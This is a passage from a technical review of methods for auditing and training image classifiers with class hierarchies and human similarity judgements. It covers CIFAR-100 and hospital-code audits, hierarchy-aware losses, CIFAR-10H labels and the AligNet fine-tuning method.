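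The third measure, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the hierarchy, A and B:

P(A, B) = share of cases in which the highest value in A exceeds the highest value in B

Boggust and colleagues used it to test whether language models prefer specific or general words. One test sentence is about where the Lake Louise ski resort is, with "Alberta" as the specific answer and "Canada" as the general one. BERT-large preferred the specific location 42% of the time when they compared only two such words per sentence, and 97% of the time when they compared the specific word and everything below it in the hierarchy with everything above it. Some of the increase may come from the number of words on each side, because a larger set has more chances to contain a high value.

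### The CIFAR-100 audit

For the image audit, Boggust and colleagues trained ResNet20, a small network, on CIFAR-100, where it reached 67.7% accuracy. They used the dataset's own hierarchy, with a single top node above the superclasses.

In nearly half of the model's decisions, its probability was confined to one class or one superclass, but these decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter, the probability was spread over at least four disjoint concepts, and these accounted for half of the mistakes. Since the overall error rate was 32.3%, the model was wrong about 12% of the time in the first group and about two-thirds of the time in the second.

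Boggust and colleagues conclude that most of the mistakes were not harmless confusions between closely related classes. The figures support this, with two qualifications. A model that confines its probability to one superclass can still be badly wrong, because it may be certain of the wrong one. Probability scattered across superclasses may also mean only that a 32-by-32-pixel photograph is hard to make out.

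Grouping classes into "people" reduced the model's uncertainty the most. It removed 74% of the uncertainty on images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, so a system that only has to detect people could probably tolerate most of that confusion. Grouping the tree classes also removed a large share of the uncertainty.

Merging classes never increases entropy, so even a useless model can show a drop. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 100 classes would have an entropy of 4.61, which would fall 35% to 3.00 at the superclass level. The 74% is well above that. A stricter baseline would shuffle the classes among the 20 superclasses and measure the drop again, but Boggust and colleagues do not report one.

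### A wrong model or a wrong hierarchy

The superclasses resolved much less of the uncertainty about "vehicles 2", "medium-sized mammals" and "non-insect invertebrates". Boggust and colleagues say this isn't necessarily a fault in the model. The split between the two vehicle groups is arbitrary, so a model has little reason to learn it. The animal groups are meaningful, but they depend on facts such as how an animal reproduces, which a tiny photograph can't show.

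Sharks and whales raise the same problem. The hierarchy puts sharks with fish and whales with aquatic mammals, so a model that assigns probability to both appears misaligned. But their distinguishing features, such as gills and blowholes, are hard to see at this resolution. Boggust and colleagues recommend better training images if the model is supposed to learn biology, or otherwise a new hierarchy based on appearance.

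That advice is sensible, but if auditors may redraw the hierarchy whenever a model departs from it, no model can fail the audit. They should choose the hierarchy before they see the errors, or change it only if they have evidence against it that doesn't come from the model.

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) tabulated several networks' errors on ImageNet. In more than 98% of the errors, the network mistook one natural object for another or one artefact for another. If the two groups are about the same size, random errors would stay within a group only about half the time. The networks had learned this division without being given the hierarchy.

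The team then looked at frequent confusions, including some between distant branches, and found many faults in the classes themselves. "Missile" appears twice under different parents, and WordNet keeps two groups of fruit on separate branches. Bolete and mushroom are separate classes even though a bolete is a kind of mushroom, so confusing the two was not a model error. Such problems affected about 5% of the classes.

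A model sometimes confuses unrelated classes because the photograph shows more than one object. Tsipras and colleagues found that people and a ResNet-50 network both confused certain groups of largely unrelated ImageNet classes. Objects from these classes often appear in the same picture, so the person and the model may have named a different object from the one in the label. In *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) found a CIFAR-100 image labelled "television" with a person on the screen. One classifier answered "boy", which a hierarchy would count as a severe mistake.

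### Four experts and a hospital dataset

Boggust and colleagues also used their method to audit human labels, with no model involved. The dataset, MIMIC-III, contains notes on hospital stays. Staff had labelled the notes with codes for diseases and procedures from ICD-9, an edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The hierarchy used in the audit had 21,116 concepts on seven levels. For each of 3,372 notes, the researchers counted how many codes fell under each concept. Two professional medical coders and two managers who oversee the use of the codes then explored the results.

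In this audit, a high co-confusion score means that two codes often appear on the same note. The experts expected some of these pairs, such as diabetes-related codes with high blood pressure. But they worried about how often catch-all codes such as "other and unspecified anemias" appeared. Coders are supposed to ask the doctor for details, and one expert called using so many unspecified codes "a no, no". A model trained on these notes could learn to overuse them too.

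The experts also noticed that the dataset had many codes for heart and hormonal diseases but few for pregnancy and childbirth. That mix is plausible for a large hospital, but a model trained on it might do badly in a maternity clinic.

These were all human faults, but one was also a fault in the hierarchy. ICD-9 includes the vague codes that the staff overused, and the WHO made many codes more specific in the next edition. The experts spent 30 to 60 minutes in an interview with the tool's developers, and the audit had no comparison group. It is therefore unclear whether the experts would have found the same problems with a simple list of the most common codes.

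### What confusion can't show

Audits of this kind have less evidence to work with as a model improves. Boggust and colleagues use a model's uncertainty as a proxy for its internal structure, and acknowledge that this fails when the model is confident and correct. *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (2020) makes a similar point about tables of errors, which would be empty for a perfect classifier no matter how it organised its classes.

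Confusions also show mostly which classes a network places close to the correct one. Most of the errors that Alsallakh and colleagues studied stayed among natural objects or among artefacts, yet the larger label-trained networks barely beat chance on broad odd-one-out triplets. These results are compatible because a network may confuse lizards mainly with other lizards regardless of where it places lizards relative to other groups. Its errors are therefore weak evidence of whether it places lizards closer to dogs or to plants.

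The other big limitation is the hierarchy. Boggust and colleagues describe theirs as human knowledge, but in the image audit it came from CIFAR-100's makers. The researchers accept that formal hierarchies leave out differences between individuals, and that their method treats every member of a category as an equally good example, although people consider a schnauzer a better example of a dog than a wolf is. A low score therefore shows that a model departs from the chosen hierarchy, but not necessarily from how most people group things.

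### Asking people about the mistakes

Olmo and colleagues came closest to an audit based on people's own answers. They used CIFAR-10, an image dataset whose ten classes include cat, dog, ship and truck. Fifty online workers saw a grid of 36 images for each class and rated how reasonable it would be to mistake that class for each of the other nine, from 0 (highly unreasonable) to 4 (highly reasonable). The result was a table of penalties for mistakes rather than a tree.

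They also asked people to rate real mistakes, to test whether automatic scores agree with human judgement. They compared a standard classifier with three trained to avoid unreasonable confusions. The automatic score combined the workers' ratings, distances in WordNet, and other people's labels for individual images. On a set of new images, the classifier trained with WordNet scored best and the one trained with the individual labels scored worst, below the standard classifier. But when people rated a sample of 60 of the more serious mistakes, the classifier trained with the individual labels had the highest average, 1.80, compared with 0.74 for the standard one. The other two averaged 1.73 and 1.74, so the top three are too close to rank, but the automatic score was wrong to place the classifier trained with the individual labels below the standard one.

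Other studies use people's judgments instead of a hierarchy to assess errors. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) compares networks' errors with the confusions of people who sorted CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes, and *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) compares the disagreements between two people, two models, or a person and a model. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), reviewers graded the remaining errors on ImageNet one at a time, and counted a mistake as major if someone who understood the class definitions would find it obviously wrong. This avoids the faults of any hierarchy, but reviewers have to grade the errors of every new model.

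No published audit appears to have built a hierarchy from ordinary people's answers and then tested a classifier's errors against it. Such an audit could help settle cases like the sharks and whales. Researchers could ask one group which animals look alike and another which are the same kind of thing, build a tree from each set of answers, and calculate abstraction match with each tree. If the model's uncertainty disappeared in the tree based on appearance but not in the one based on kind, the model would be grouping animals by looks, much as people do when asked to. If it disappeared in neither, the mismatch would more likely come from the model than from the choice of hierarchy.

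A table of ratings like Olmo and colleagues' would be enough to grade individual mistakes, and could record that mistaking one category for another is worse than the reverse. But to see how far up the tree a model's uncertainty extends, auditors need the tree's levels.

Cost is a weak reason not to collect human ratings for CIFAR-100. Olmo and colleagues considered its 4,950 pairs of classes too expensive to rate and used WordNet instead, but they had paid each worker only $2 for 90 ratings. At that rate, ten ratings for every pair would cost about $1,100, and average linkage could turn the ratings into a tree.

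## Training experiments that use a hierarchy of labels

Researchers can use a hierarchy to train a model as well as to audit it afterwards. The experiments below cover only the step from a hierarchy to a trained model. Their hierarchies came from WordNet, biology, the researchers themselves or a language model, and none came from people's answers about how categories fit together. A few of the studies used people's similarity judgements to test the trained model.

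### Four ways to put a tree into training

The two models discussed earlier each assign 70% to the correct answer, poodle. One gives golden retriever 29% and truck 1%, and the other gives golden retriever 1% and truck 29%. The ordinary loss is 0.36 for both. One possible tree has poodle and golden retriever under dog, and dog and truck under a single top node.

The simplest change is to give each picture labels at several levels, here "poodle" and "dog", and average the two losses:

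½ · L(broad label) + ½ · L(narrow label)

If a model's probability for dog is the sum of its probabilities for the two breeds, the first model gives dog 99% and the second only 71%.

Another way is to weight errors by distance in the tree. One can multiply the probability of each wrong answer by the height of the ancestor it shares with the right one, and train the model to make the total small. Bertinetto and colleagues instead break the probability of a class into steps down the tree, so that p(poodle) = p(dog) · p(poodle | dog), and give each step its own weight:

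L = −Σ λ(c) · log p(c | parent of c), with λ(c) = exp(−α · depth of c)

The sum runs over the correct class and its ancestors, except the top node. When α is 0, this is the ordinary loss. A larger α makes the early steps, such as dog or truck, count more relative to the later ones.

Soft labels change the target instead of the loss. In place of a one-hot label, each class A gets a share that shrinks with its distance from the correct class C:

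y(A) = exp(−β · d(A, C)) / Σ exp(−β · d(B, C))

Here d is the height of two classes' lowest shared ancestor divided by the height of the tree, and the sum runs over all classes B. When β is 5, the label for a poodle is about 92% poodle, 8% golden retriever and less than 1% truck.

| Loss | 29% on golden retriever | 29% on truck |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Labels at two levels | 0.18 | 0.35 |
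| Wrong answers times height | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Weighted steps, α = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Only the numbers within a row are comparable. Each of the new losses is lower for the model that confuses two dogs.

The fourth method arranges the classes' positions in the representation to match the tree. It uses the cophenetic correlation, the same measure that shows how well a tree fits people's answers. *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport* (2024) defines it as an ordinary correlation between two sets of distances:

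r = Σ (t − t̄)(ρ − ρ̄) / √(Σ (t − t̄)² · Σ (ρ − ρ̄)²)

For each pair of classes, t is their distance in the tree and ρ is the distance between their average representations. The bars mark averages over all pairs. In the small tree, the two dogs are 2 steps apart and each is 3 steps from truck. If the dogs' average representations are 5 apart, and 4 and 6 from truck's, the correlation r is 0. If training changes these distances to 2, 5 and 6, r rises to 0.97. Adding −r to the loss makes training favor such changes.

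### Basic-level labels

In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a network learns everyday names such as "dog" instead of breed names. They used 308 basic-level labels that Panqu Wang and Garrison Cottrell had assigned to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All their models used the Inception v3 design. One learned the 1,000 narrow labels, one the 308 basic ones, and two learned one set first and then trained further on both.

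Peterson and colleagues built a tree from each model's representations. The tree for the model trained on narrow labels had no clear structure, while the tree for the model trained on basic labels had three main branches, for dogs, other natural things and artificial things. Dogs got their own branch because they make up more than a tenth of ImageNet. The division between natural and artificial things is more interesting because it isn't in any of the 308 labels.

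The team also compared the models with people's similarity ratings for 120 photographs. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each model explained.

| Training | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Narrow labels only | 38% |
| Basic labels only | 57% |
| Basic first, then narrow added | 41% |
| Narrow first, then basic added | 57% |

The basic labels clearly helped this network. But VGG, trained only on the narrow labels, had already explained 58% of the variation in ratings of animal photographs, so a network can score this high without basic labels. The basic classes were also both fewer (308 instead of 1,000) and more natural, and the experiment did not test these differences separately. A third model, trained on 308 random groups of the original 1,000 classes, would have separated the two effects.

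In another test, the models had to generalise a new word. People who see one Dalmatian called a "dax" tend to accept other dogs as daxes, but become stricter after seeing three Dalmatians. The models that had learned basic labels behaved similarly, while the model trained only on narrow labels hardly extended the word to other breeds. The models' stricter behaviour after three examples is weaker evidence that they generalise like people, because Peterson and colleagues built it into their formula by multiplying distances by the number of examples.

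### Superordinate labels first

In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) grouped 30 basic-level ImageNet categories into ten broader categories of three, such as mammals, fruit and tools. They trained a small network, with about a million parameters, on the basic labels alone, on the broader labels alone, or on both sets one after the other, in each order.

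The network that learned the groups first and the basic categories second was generally the best at recognising distorted pictures, especially noisy or blurred ones. It also relied more on shape, as people tend to. When the team gave objects the surface texture of something else, this network's basic-level answer matched the shape in 59% of the cases where it matched either the shape or the texture. Its accuracy still fell by about half under distortions that hardly bother people.

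To compare the networks with people, the team collected 9,697 odd-one-out answers from 51 online workers.

| Triplet | Basic labels only | Group labels only | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items from one group, such as lemon, orange, minivan | 87% | about 90% | 92% |
| Three different groups, such as orangutan, minivan, lemon | 59% | 63% | 80% |

The gain in the first row is unsurprising because the group labels practically give the answer. The second row is better evidence because the labels don't specify whether an orangutan is more like a lemon or a minivan. On triplets from a single group, such as lemon, orange and banana, the networks trained on both kinds of label scored 62% and the network trained on only basic labels scored 56%, but that difference could be due to chance.

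The two studies got conflicting results on the order in which to teach labels. Peterson and colleagues' network lost most of its advantage when narrow labels came last, while Ahn and colleagues got their most robust network by teaching the narrower labels last. The studies used different hierarchy levels, networks and numbers of classes, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible for the conflict.

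### When broad labels get in the way

Broad labels can also hurt. Chang, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"*, trained a network to name both the order and the family of a photographed bird, two levels of biological classification of which the order is the broader. They varied how much each task counted:

α · L(order) + β · L(family)

Giving families more weight also made the network better at naming orders, but giving orders more weight made it worse at naming families. The researchers' explanation is that telling families apart requires small details that also help identify orders, whereas the features that are enough to identify an order may be useless for telling its families apart.

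One approach is to divide the model's representation into one part for each level of the hierarchy. The classifier for the broad level takes the finer parts as input, but its errors don't change them during training. Models trained this way did better at every level.

Chang and colleagues also asked 50 people to choose the most suitable label for photographs of birds. People chose the species 36% of the time, the family 30% and the order 29%. People who knew more about birds preferred narrower names, but even the experts would have liked more than one label in close to 80% of their choices. These preferences are a good reason to train a classifier on several levels, even if accuracy does not improve.

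*Integrating domain knowledge* (2018) reports that a hierarchy improved accuracy on ImageNet and on a collection of North American birds, but only made training faster on CIFAR-100. Possible reasons why accuracy didn't improve on CIFAR-100 include its tiny pictures, errors in matching its classes to an outside hierarchy, and that classes related in meaning don't always look alike.

### Milder mistakes, but more of them

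Bertinetto and colleagues aimed to make mistakes less severe rather than less frequent. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on 608 ImageNet classes with a WordNet tree of height 13, and on 1,010 iNaturalist species with an eight-level biological tree. Severity is again the height of the lowest ancestor shared by the predicted and correct classes, and correct answers count as zero in the last column.

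| Dataset and loss | Wrong answers | Severity per mistake | Severity per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet, weighted steps, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, weighted steps, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet, soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist, ordinary | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist, weighted steps, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
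| iNaturalist, soft labels, β = 30 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| iNaturalist, soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

On iNaturalist, a light use of the hierarchy made mistakes slightly milder without reducing accuracy. On ImageNet, reducing severity noticeably also lowered accuracy by nearly six percentage points. Judging by the last column, the stronger settings seem to do more harm than good, because the extra mistakes outweigh the reduction in the severity of each one. A designer would choose them only if a severe mistake is much worse than its height in the tree suggests.

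Part of the drawback of soft labels comes from the formula. With β at 5, even the most distant class gets exp(−5), or 0.7%, of the correct class's share. That is negligible for a single class, but the 607 wrong classes together leave the correct class with less than a fifth of the label. Training then does little to push the network to score the correct class far above the rest.

Soft labels are more attractive when a system shows several candidates. On ImageNet, soft labels with β set to 5 reduced the average distance between the five most probable classes and the correct one from 5.63 to 5.19. Someone searching for a photograph of a poodle might therefore see more dogs among the suggestions, even if the first suggestion is wrong more often.

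### Arranging the classes like the tree

Zeng, Tachet des Combes and Zhao (2023), in *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy*, used the fourth method and found no such trade-off. On CIFAR-100, adding the correlation to the ordinary loss raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.5% on the 100 classes and from 85.6% to 87.0% on the 20 superclasses. The correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.84, so the network's arrangement of the classes came much closer to the dataset's. On four sets of ImageNet classes grouped by appearance, accuracy on the narrow classes rose by one to two percentage points.

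In a harder test, Zeng and colleagues trained the network on 60 of CIFAR-100's classes, three from each superclass, and tested it on the other 40. The network placed new classes in the right superclass 44.6% of the time, up from 42.9%. But when it learned each new class from a single example, accuracy fell from 28.1% to 25.7%. Training had pulled everything within a superclass closer together, so a new aquatic mammal was easier to recognise as an aquatic mammal but harder to tell from other aquatic mammals. Chang and colleagues found a similar conflict between levels of the hierarchy in birds.

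A flat space is not ideal for a big tree, because the number of branches can grow much faster than the room for them. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) therefore uses hyperbolic space, a curved space in which room grows quickly with distance from the centre. The choice of loss may matter more than the curvature, however. *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval* (Shi, 2026) compared flat and curved spaces, each with two losses that use the tree, and scored them from 0 to 1 on finding birds of a different species from the same genus or family. Changing the loss raised the score by 0.04 to 0.05, while changing the space raised it by 0.01 or less.

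### Classifiers that name broader and narrower concepts

The methods so far use the hierarchy in training but show the user only a class name. Other models also show the hierarchy. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019) built an early one for 15 ImageNet classes in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*. It classifies a capuchin monkey as an animal, then a primate, then a capuchin, and at each step shows which parts of the picture resemble stored examples. It can also stop at a broader category, so if it was trained on rifles but not handguns, it can label a handgun a weapon without labelling it a rifle.

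Such a model normally needs labels at every level. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* reduces that work by finding the narrower concepts automatically. It starts from a network that first estimates whether concepts such as "contains vegetables" apply to a picture, and then uses them to choose a class. For each concept the network produces two lists of numbers, one for the concept being present and one for its absence, and mixes them:

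c = p · c(present) + (1 − p) · c(absent)

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Although the training labels mention only vegetables, the mixed list often also contains information about which vegetables. A method called Concept Splitting extracts it:

1. Run the trained network on all the training pictures and save the list for "contains vegetables".
2. Separate the pictures in which the network detects vegetables from the others.
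3. For each set, train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild every list from only a few active features.
4. Treat each feature as a possible narrower concept, and label the pictures that activate it.
5. Look at the pictures that activate it most strongly to work out what it means, perhaps onions.

The researchers then train a new network, a Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model, on the original labels and the discovered ones. In a test with 20 people, participants accepted 68% of the narrower concepts as examples of the broader one or as the same thing, compared with 4% for random words, which are an easy control to beat. They agreed that a picture showed the narrower concept only 55% of the time, so many of the automatic labels or names were wrong.

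The extra detail reduced accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the new network got 78% of pictures right, compared with 79% for the version without narrower concepts and 77% for an ordinary network. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the new network got 74% right, compared with 76% for the version without narrower concepts and 80% for the ordinary network.

A user can correct the model while it is working. If it detects onions in a picture without any, the user can set the probability of onions to zero, and the model recalculates its answer. If it misses onions that are there, the user can set the probability to one. The model also marks vegetables as present, since onions are vegetables. But the same correction sets every other narrower concept under vegetables to zero, which is a problem when the picture also contains carrots. Corrections often improved the final answer, but some made no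 difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) extended their method to another level, such as red apple under apple. Their autoencoder has a second set of features under each first-level feature, which can be active only when that first-level feature is. On computer-generated kitchen scenes, the model ranked a picture with a given concept above one without it about 80% of the time at both new levels. But they scored only the discovered concepts that matched one on a prepared list, so this figure leaves out any features that meant nothing recognisable. Some corrections again lowered accuracy.

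Other designs start with a complete hierarchy. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* penalises contradictory answers such as "cat" at the broad level and "golden retriever" at the narrow one. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, force the explanation to follow a single path down the tree, so a picture of a cat cannot count as both an animal and a vehicle. Their method keeps several paths open in case the first choice was wrong. It recovered the correct path, as defined by WordNet or by a hierarchy generated by a program, more accurately than methods that ignore the tree. It also classified better than the other interpretable models when there were only a few pictures per class.

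### Does it matter which hierarchy?

Several researchers have trained classifiers on a scrambled hierarchy to test whether any grouping helps, in which case there would be no point in asking people for theirs. The results depend on what the researchers measure.

A meaningless hierarchy can work about as well as a sensible one for training a network to recognise individual classes. Ahn and colleagues trained a network first on meaningless groups, such as flute, lemon and lion, and then on the basic labels. It was sometimes as resistant to distortion as a network trained first on real groups, and sometimes matched brain activity just as well. They do not report how it did on the odd-one-out triplets. Bertinetto and colleagues found that, at several settings, a randomised hierarchy gave fewer wrong answers than the real one.

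*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) suggests a reason. Networks trained on shuffled superclasses separated the classes inside them much better than networks trained on the real ones. A network can recognise mammals by features they share and ignore many of the differences between a lion and a gazelle. But if a shuffled superclass contains a flute, a lemon and a lion, which have almost nothing in common, the network has to learn each separately. This helps it recognise lions but doesn't teach it what they share with other animals.

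The content of the hierarchy greatly affects how severe the mistakes are. In Bertinetto and colleagues' test, mistakes were far more severe with the randomised hierarchy. They scored each network against its own tree, so the result shows that a random tree is hard to learn from photographs, but not how a network trained with one would score on the real tree. *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021) found the same problem with sounds when it compared a standard classification of instruments with ten random versions. The best random tree gave about the same recognition score but much more severe mistakes, and the worst made both recognition and severity worse than using no tree.

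In Shi's experiments on birds, training on the biological tree also led to substantially better retrieval than training on a shuffled tree of the same shape. But the test was to find birds that are close in a biological tree, so training on that tree had an obvious advantage.

A network can learn a hierarchy that is not visible in the pictures, at least when there are few classes. Zeng and colleagues grouped handwritten digits into odd and even, which has nothing to do with their shapes. The correlation with this tree rose from 0.11 to almost 1, and accuracy on the ten digits stayed at about 99%. Bertinetto and colleagues' random tree may have failed because an arbitrary arrangement of 1,010 species is much harder to learn than one of ten easy classes.

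None of these comparisons includes a hierarchy built from people's answers, and no experiment seems to have trained the same model on an elicited hierarchy, the dataset's own and a shuffled one. *Inducing a hierarchy for multi-class classification problems* (2021) comes close. It compares CIFAR-100's superclasses with groups that a program derived from the data and with random groups of the same sizes, but it has no groups from people. Without a shuffled version, better accuracy after training on an elicited hierarchy would be poor evidence that people's categories had helped, since a hierarchy that grouped flute, lemon and lion together might also have improved accuracy.

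## Training experiments that use people's similarity judgements

Researchers can also train a model directly on people's answers, without first building a hierarchy from them. The studies below do this with two kinds of answer: the names people give to a picture and their choices of the odd one out.

### Labels that keep people's doubts

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) made new labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 by asking 2,571 online workers to sort the images into the dataset's ten classes. About 51 people judged each image, giving 511,400 answers. The images are tiny, so people sometimes disagreed, and each new label records the share of votes that each class received. The team named the result CIFAR-10H.

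Suppose 70% of people see a cat in a blurry picture and 30% see a dog. The loss is then

−0.7 · log p(cat) − 0.3 · log p(dog)

If an image's label is 70% cat and 30% dog, a model that predicts those same probabilities has a loss of 0.61, while one that predicts 98% cat and 1% dog has a loss of 1.40. The second model would have the lower loss if the label were simply "cat".

The team trained eight kinds of network on these labels and, for comparison, on ordinary ones. With people's labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less typical images, in which a zebra, for example, counts as a horse. The networks' probabilities improved more than their top answers did, and the networks were much less confident when wrong.

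The gains are modest, though each network learned from only 9,000 images. CIFAR-10H records how people name single pictures, which is only indirect evidence of how they organise categories. If everyone names a clear photograph "cat", their answers give no information about whether they consider cats more like dogs or trucks.

*HumanDec* (2026) compared training on people's choices with training on correct labels in a task with 16 classes. Models trained on correct labels were generally better at predicting people's answers overall, but models trained on people's choices were better at predicting which wrong answer a person would give.

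### Rearranging a finished model

Odd-one-out answers contain more information about how categories relate. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used them to adjust models that had already finished training. They left each network as it was and applied a linear transformation to its representations:

x′ = Wx + b

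Here x is the representation of an image, W is a table of weights and b is a list of numbers to add. The team chose W and b to predict the 4.7 million odd-one-out answers in THINGS.

The simplest version matched people's answers better but disrupted the fine distinctions that the network had learned. After the transformation, only 12.2% of ImageNet validation photographs kept the same nearest neighbour, the photograph most similar to them according to the network. The THINGS data can't prevent this because they include only one photograph per object, and the objects in each triplet are mostly unrelated.

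The improved method, called gLocal, looks for the smallest value of

(1 − α) · L(global) + α · L(local) + λ · ‖W − w̄I‖²

L(global) is the error in predicting people's answers. L(local) measures how much the transformation changes each image's similarities to other images, mainly its nearest neighbours. The last term penalises a W that does more than stretch or shrink the whole representation evenly. In that term, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged, and w̄ is the average weight on W's diagonal. The numbers α and λ set the balance between the terms.

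With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour, and the models matched people's judgements only slightly less well than with the simple version. The gLocal models were also better at learning categories from a few examples and at spotting images that did not belong to a category, whereas the simple version made performance on such tasks worse.

A linear transformation can only recombine what a representation already contains. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, says in a summary of Muttenthaler's thesis that linear alignment improved only large image-text models trained on billions of pictures. Smaller models needed deeper changes.

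### AligNet, step by step

Deeper changes mean adjusting all the numbers inside a model, and THINGS has too few photographs for that. According to Lampinen and Greff, powerful models quickly overfit to this small set and forget many of their earlier skills. In *Nature* in November 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues published a way around the problem, called AligNet. It trains one model to imitate people and then uses that model to answer millions of new questions:

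1. Fit a "teacher" to people's answers. The teacher is a large image-text model, SigLIP-So400m, with a linear transformation on top.
2. Run ImageNet's 1.28 million training images through the teacher and divide them into 500 clusters of similar images.
3. Draw 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
4. Have the teacher answer each triplet with a probability for each possible pair.
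5. Fine-tune other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

The teacher has to learn how divided people are over each triplet, as well as which answers they choose. THINGS covers so many different triplets that few have enough answers to measure this division. The team therefore estimated it with a statistical model called VICE, which describes each object by a list of numbers, each with a margin of uncertainty. They drew 50 random versions of these lists, calculated the probability of each answer from every version, and averaged the results. They then fitted the teacher's transformation to these averages, with gLocal's penalty on W but without its L(local) term.

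For the teacher and the students, the probability that a pair stays together is

p = exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)

The sum runs over the three pairs in the triplet, and s is the cosine similarity without the division by the lists' lengths. The temperature τ makes the probabilities more even when it is higher. It is 1 for the teacher and 100 for the students. The loss for a triplet is

L = Σ p(teacher) · log [p(teacher) / p(student)]

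This is zero when all three probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. (The journal version has a stray minus sign in front, which would reward students for disagreeing with the teacher.)

Here is an example with invented similarities for a cat, a fox and a starfish.

| Pair kept together | Teacher: similarity, probability | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and fox | 3, 82% | 100, 23% | 250, 70% |
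| Fox and starfish | 1, 11% | 200, 63% | 120, 19% |
| Cat and starfish | 0.5, 7% | 50, 14% | 60, 11% |
| Loss | | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The teacher's 82% is e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e^0.5), or 20.1 / 24.5. The student's similarities are first divided by 100, so its 23% is e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e^0.5). The loss before training is

0.82 · log(0.82/0.23) + 0.11 · log(0.11/0.63) + 0.07 · log(0.07/0.14) ≈ 0.80

Without the division by 100, the student would give almost all the probability to the fox and the starfish, and its probabilities could not reflect any uncertainty.

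The full objective adds a penalty, λ · ‖θ* − θ†‖², where θ* is the student's parameters before fine-tuning and θ† is its parameters during fine-tuning. The penalty limits how far the parameters drift, which helps the student retain what it learned earlier.

### Agreement with people

The linear transformation raised the teacher's score on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%, close to the noise ceiling of 66.67% given in the paper. The students scored between 59.4% and 62.5%.

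Levels is a harder test, with broad, within-class and boundary triplets. The supplement from Muttenthaler and colleagues compares AligNet with two simpler methods. One trains students in the same way but uses the original teacher, before it was fitted to people's answers. The other fits a linear transformation to each model's representations and leaves the model itself unchanged. These are the scores on broad triplets, such as a teapot, a lizard and a bus.

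| Model | Unadapted | Unfitted teacher | Linear transformation | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 40.1% | 58.8% | 46.3% | 67.1% |
| ViT-B, labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L, labels | 35.5% | 57.8% | 41.8% | 68.6% |
| DINOv1, images only | 52.4% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, images only | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| CapPa, captions | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
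| SigLIP, images with text | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

AligNet brought every model to between 65.7% and 68.6%. For CapPa and SigLIP, a linear transformation did about as well, so these models already contained the information and only its weighting had to change. The three models trained on ImageNet labels gained little from a linear transformation but a great deal from AligNet.

For the three label-trained models, about two-thirds of that gain came from copying the unfitted teacher and so did not depend on people's judgements. That teacher scored only 50.2%, lower than the models that copied it. Training on pairs from the same cluster may have helped, but it can't help every model, because DINOv2 got worse.

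On within-class triplets, such as three beagles, AligNet models scored between 58.9% and 62.9%. All the label-trained models improved, but DINOv1's score did not change. Any improvement on these triplets is surprising, since THINGS has none of this kind. On boundary triplets, with two images from one class, the scores were between 93.1% and 94.2%.

The AligNet scores on broad triplets are higher than the 61.92% rate at which one person agreed with the others. The scores measure agreement with the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's, and a model fitted to thousands of people's answers learns the typical choice. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models judge similarity better than people do.

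AligNet also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. Disagreement among the people who judged a triplet correlated with response times at only 0.33, though five answers give only a crude measure of disagreement.

AligNet improved the match with people's similarity ratings for animals and automobiles, but made no clear difference for fruits, vegetables or furniture. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths had collected these ratings in 2018. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles. If so, a project that collects such judgements should choose objects to suit the classifier it is meant to improve.

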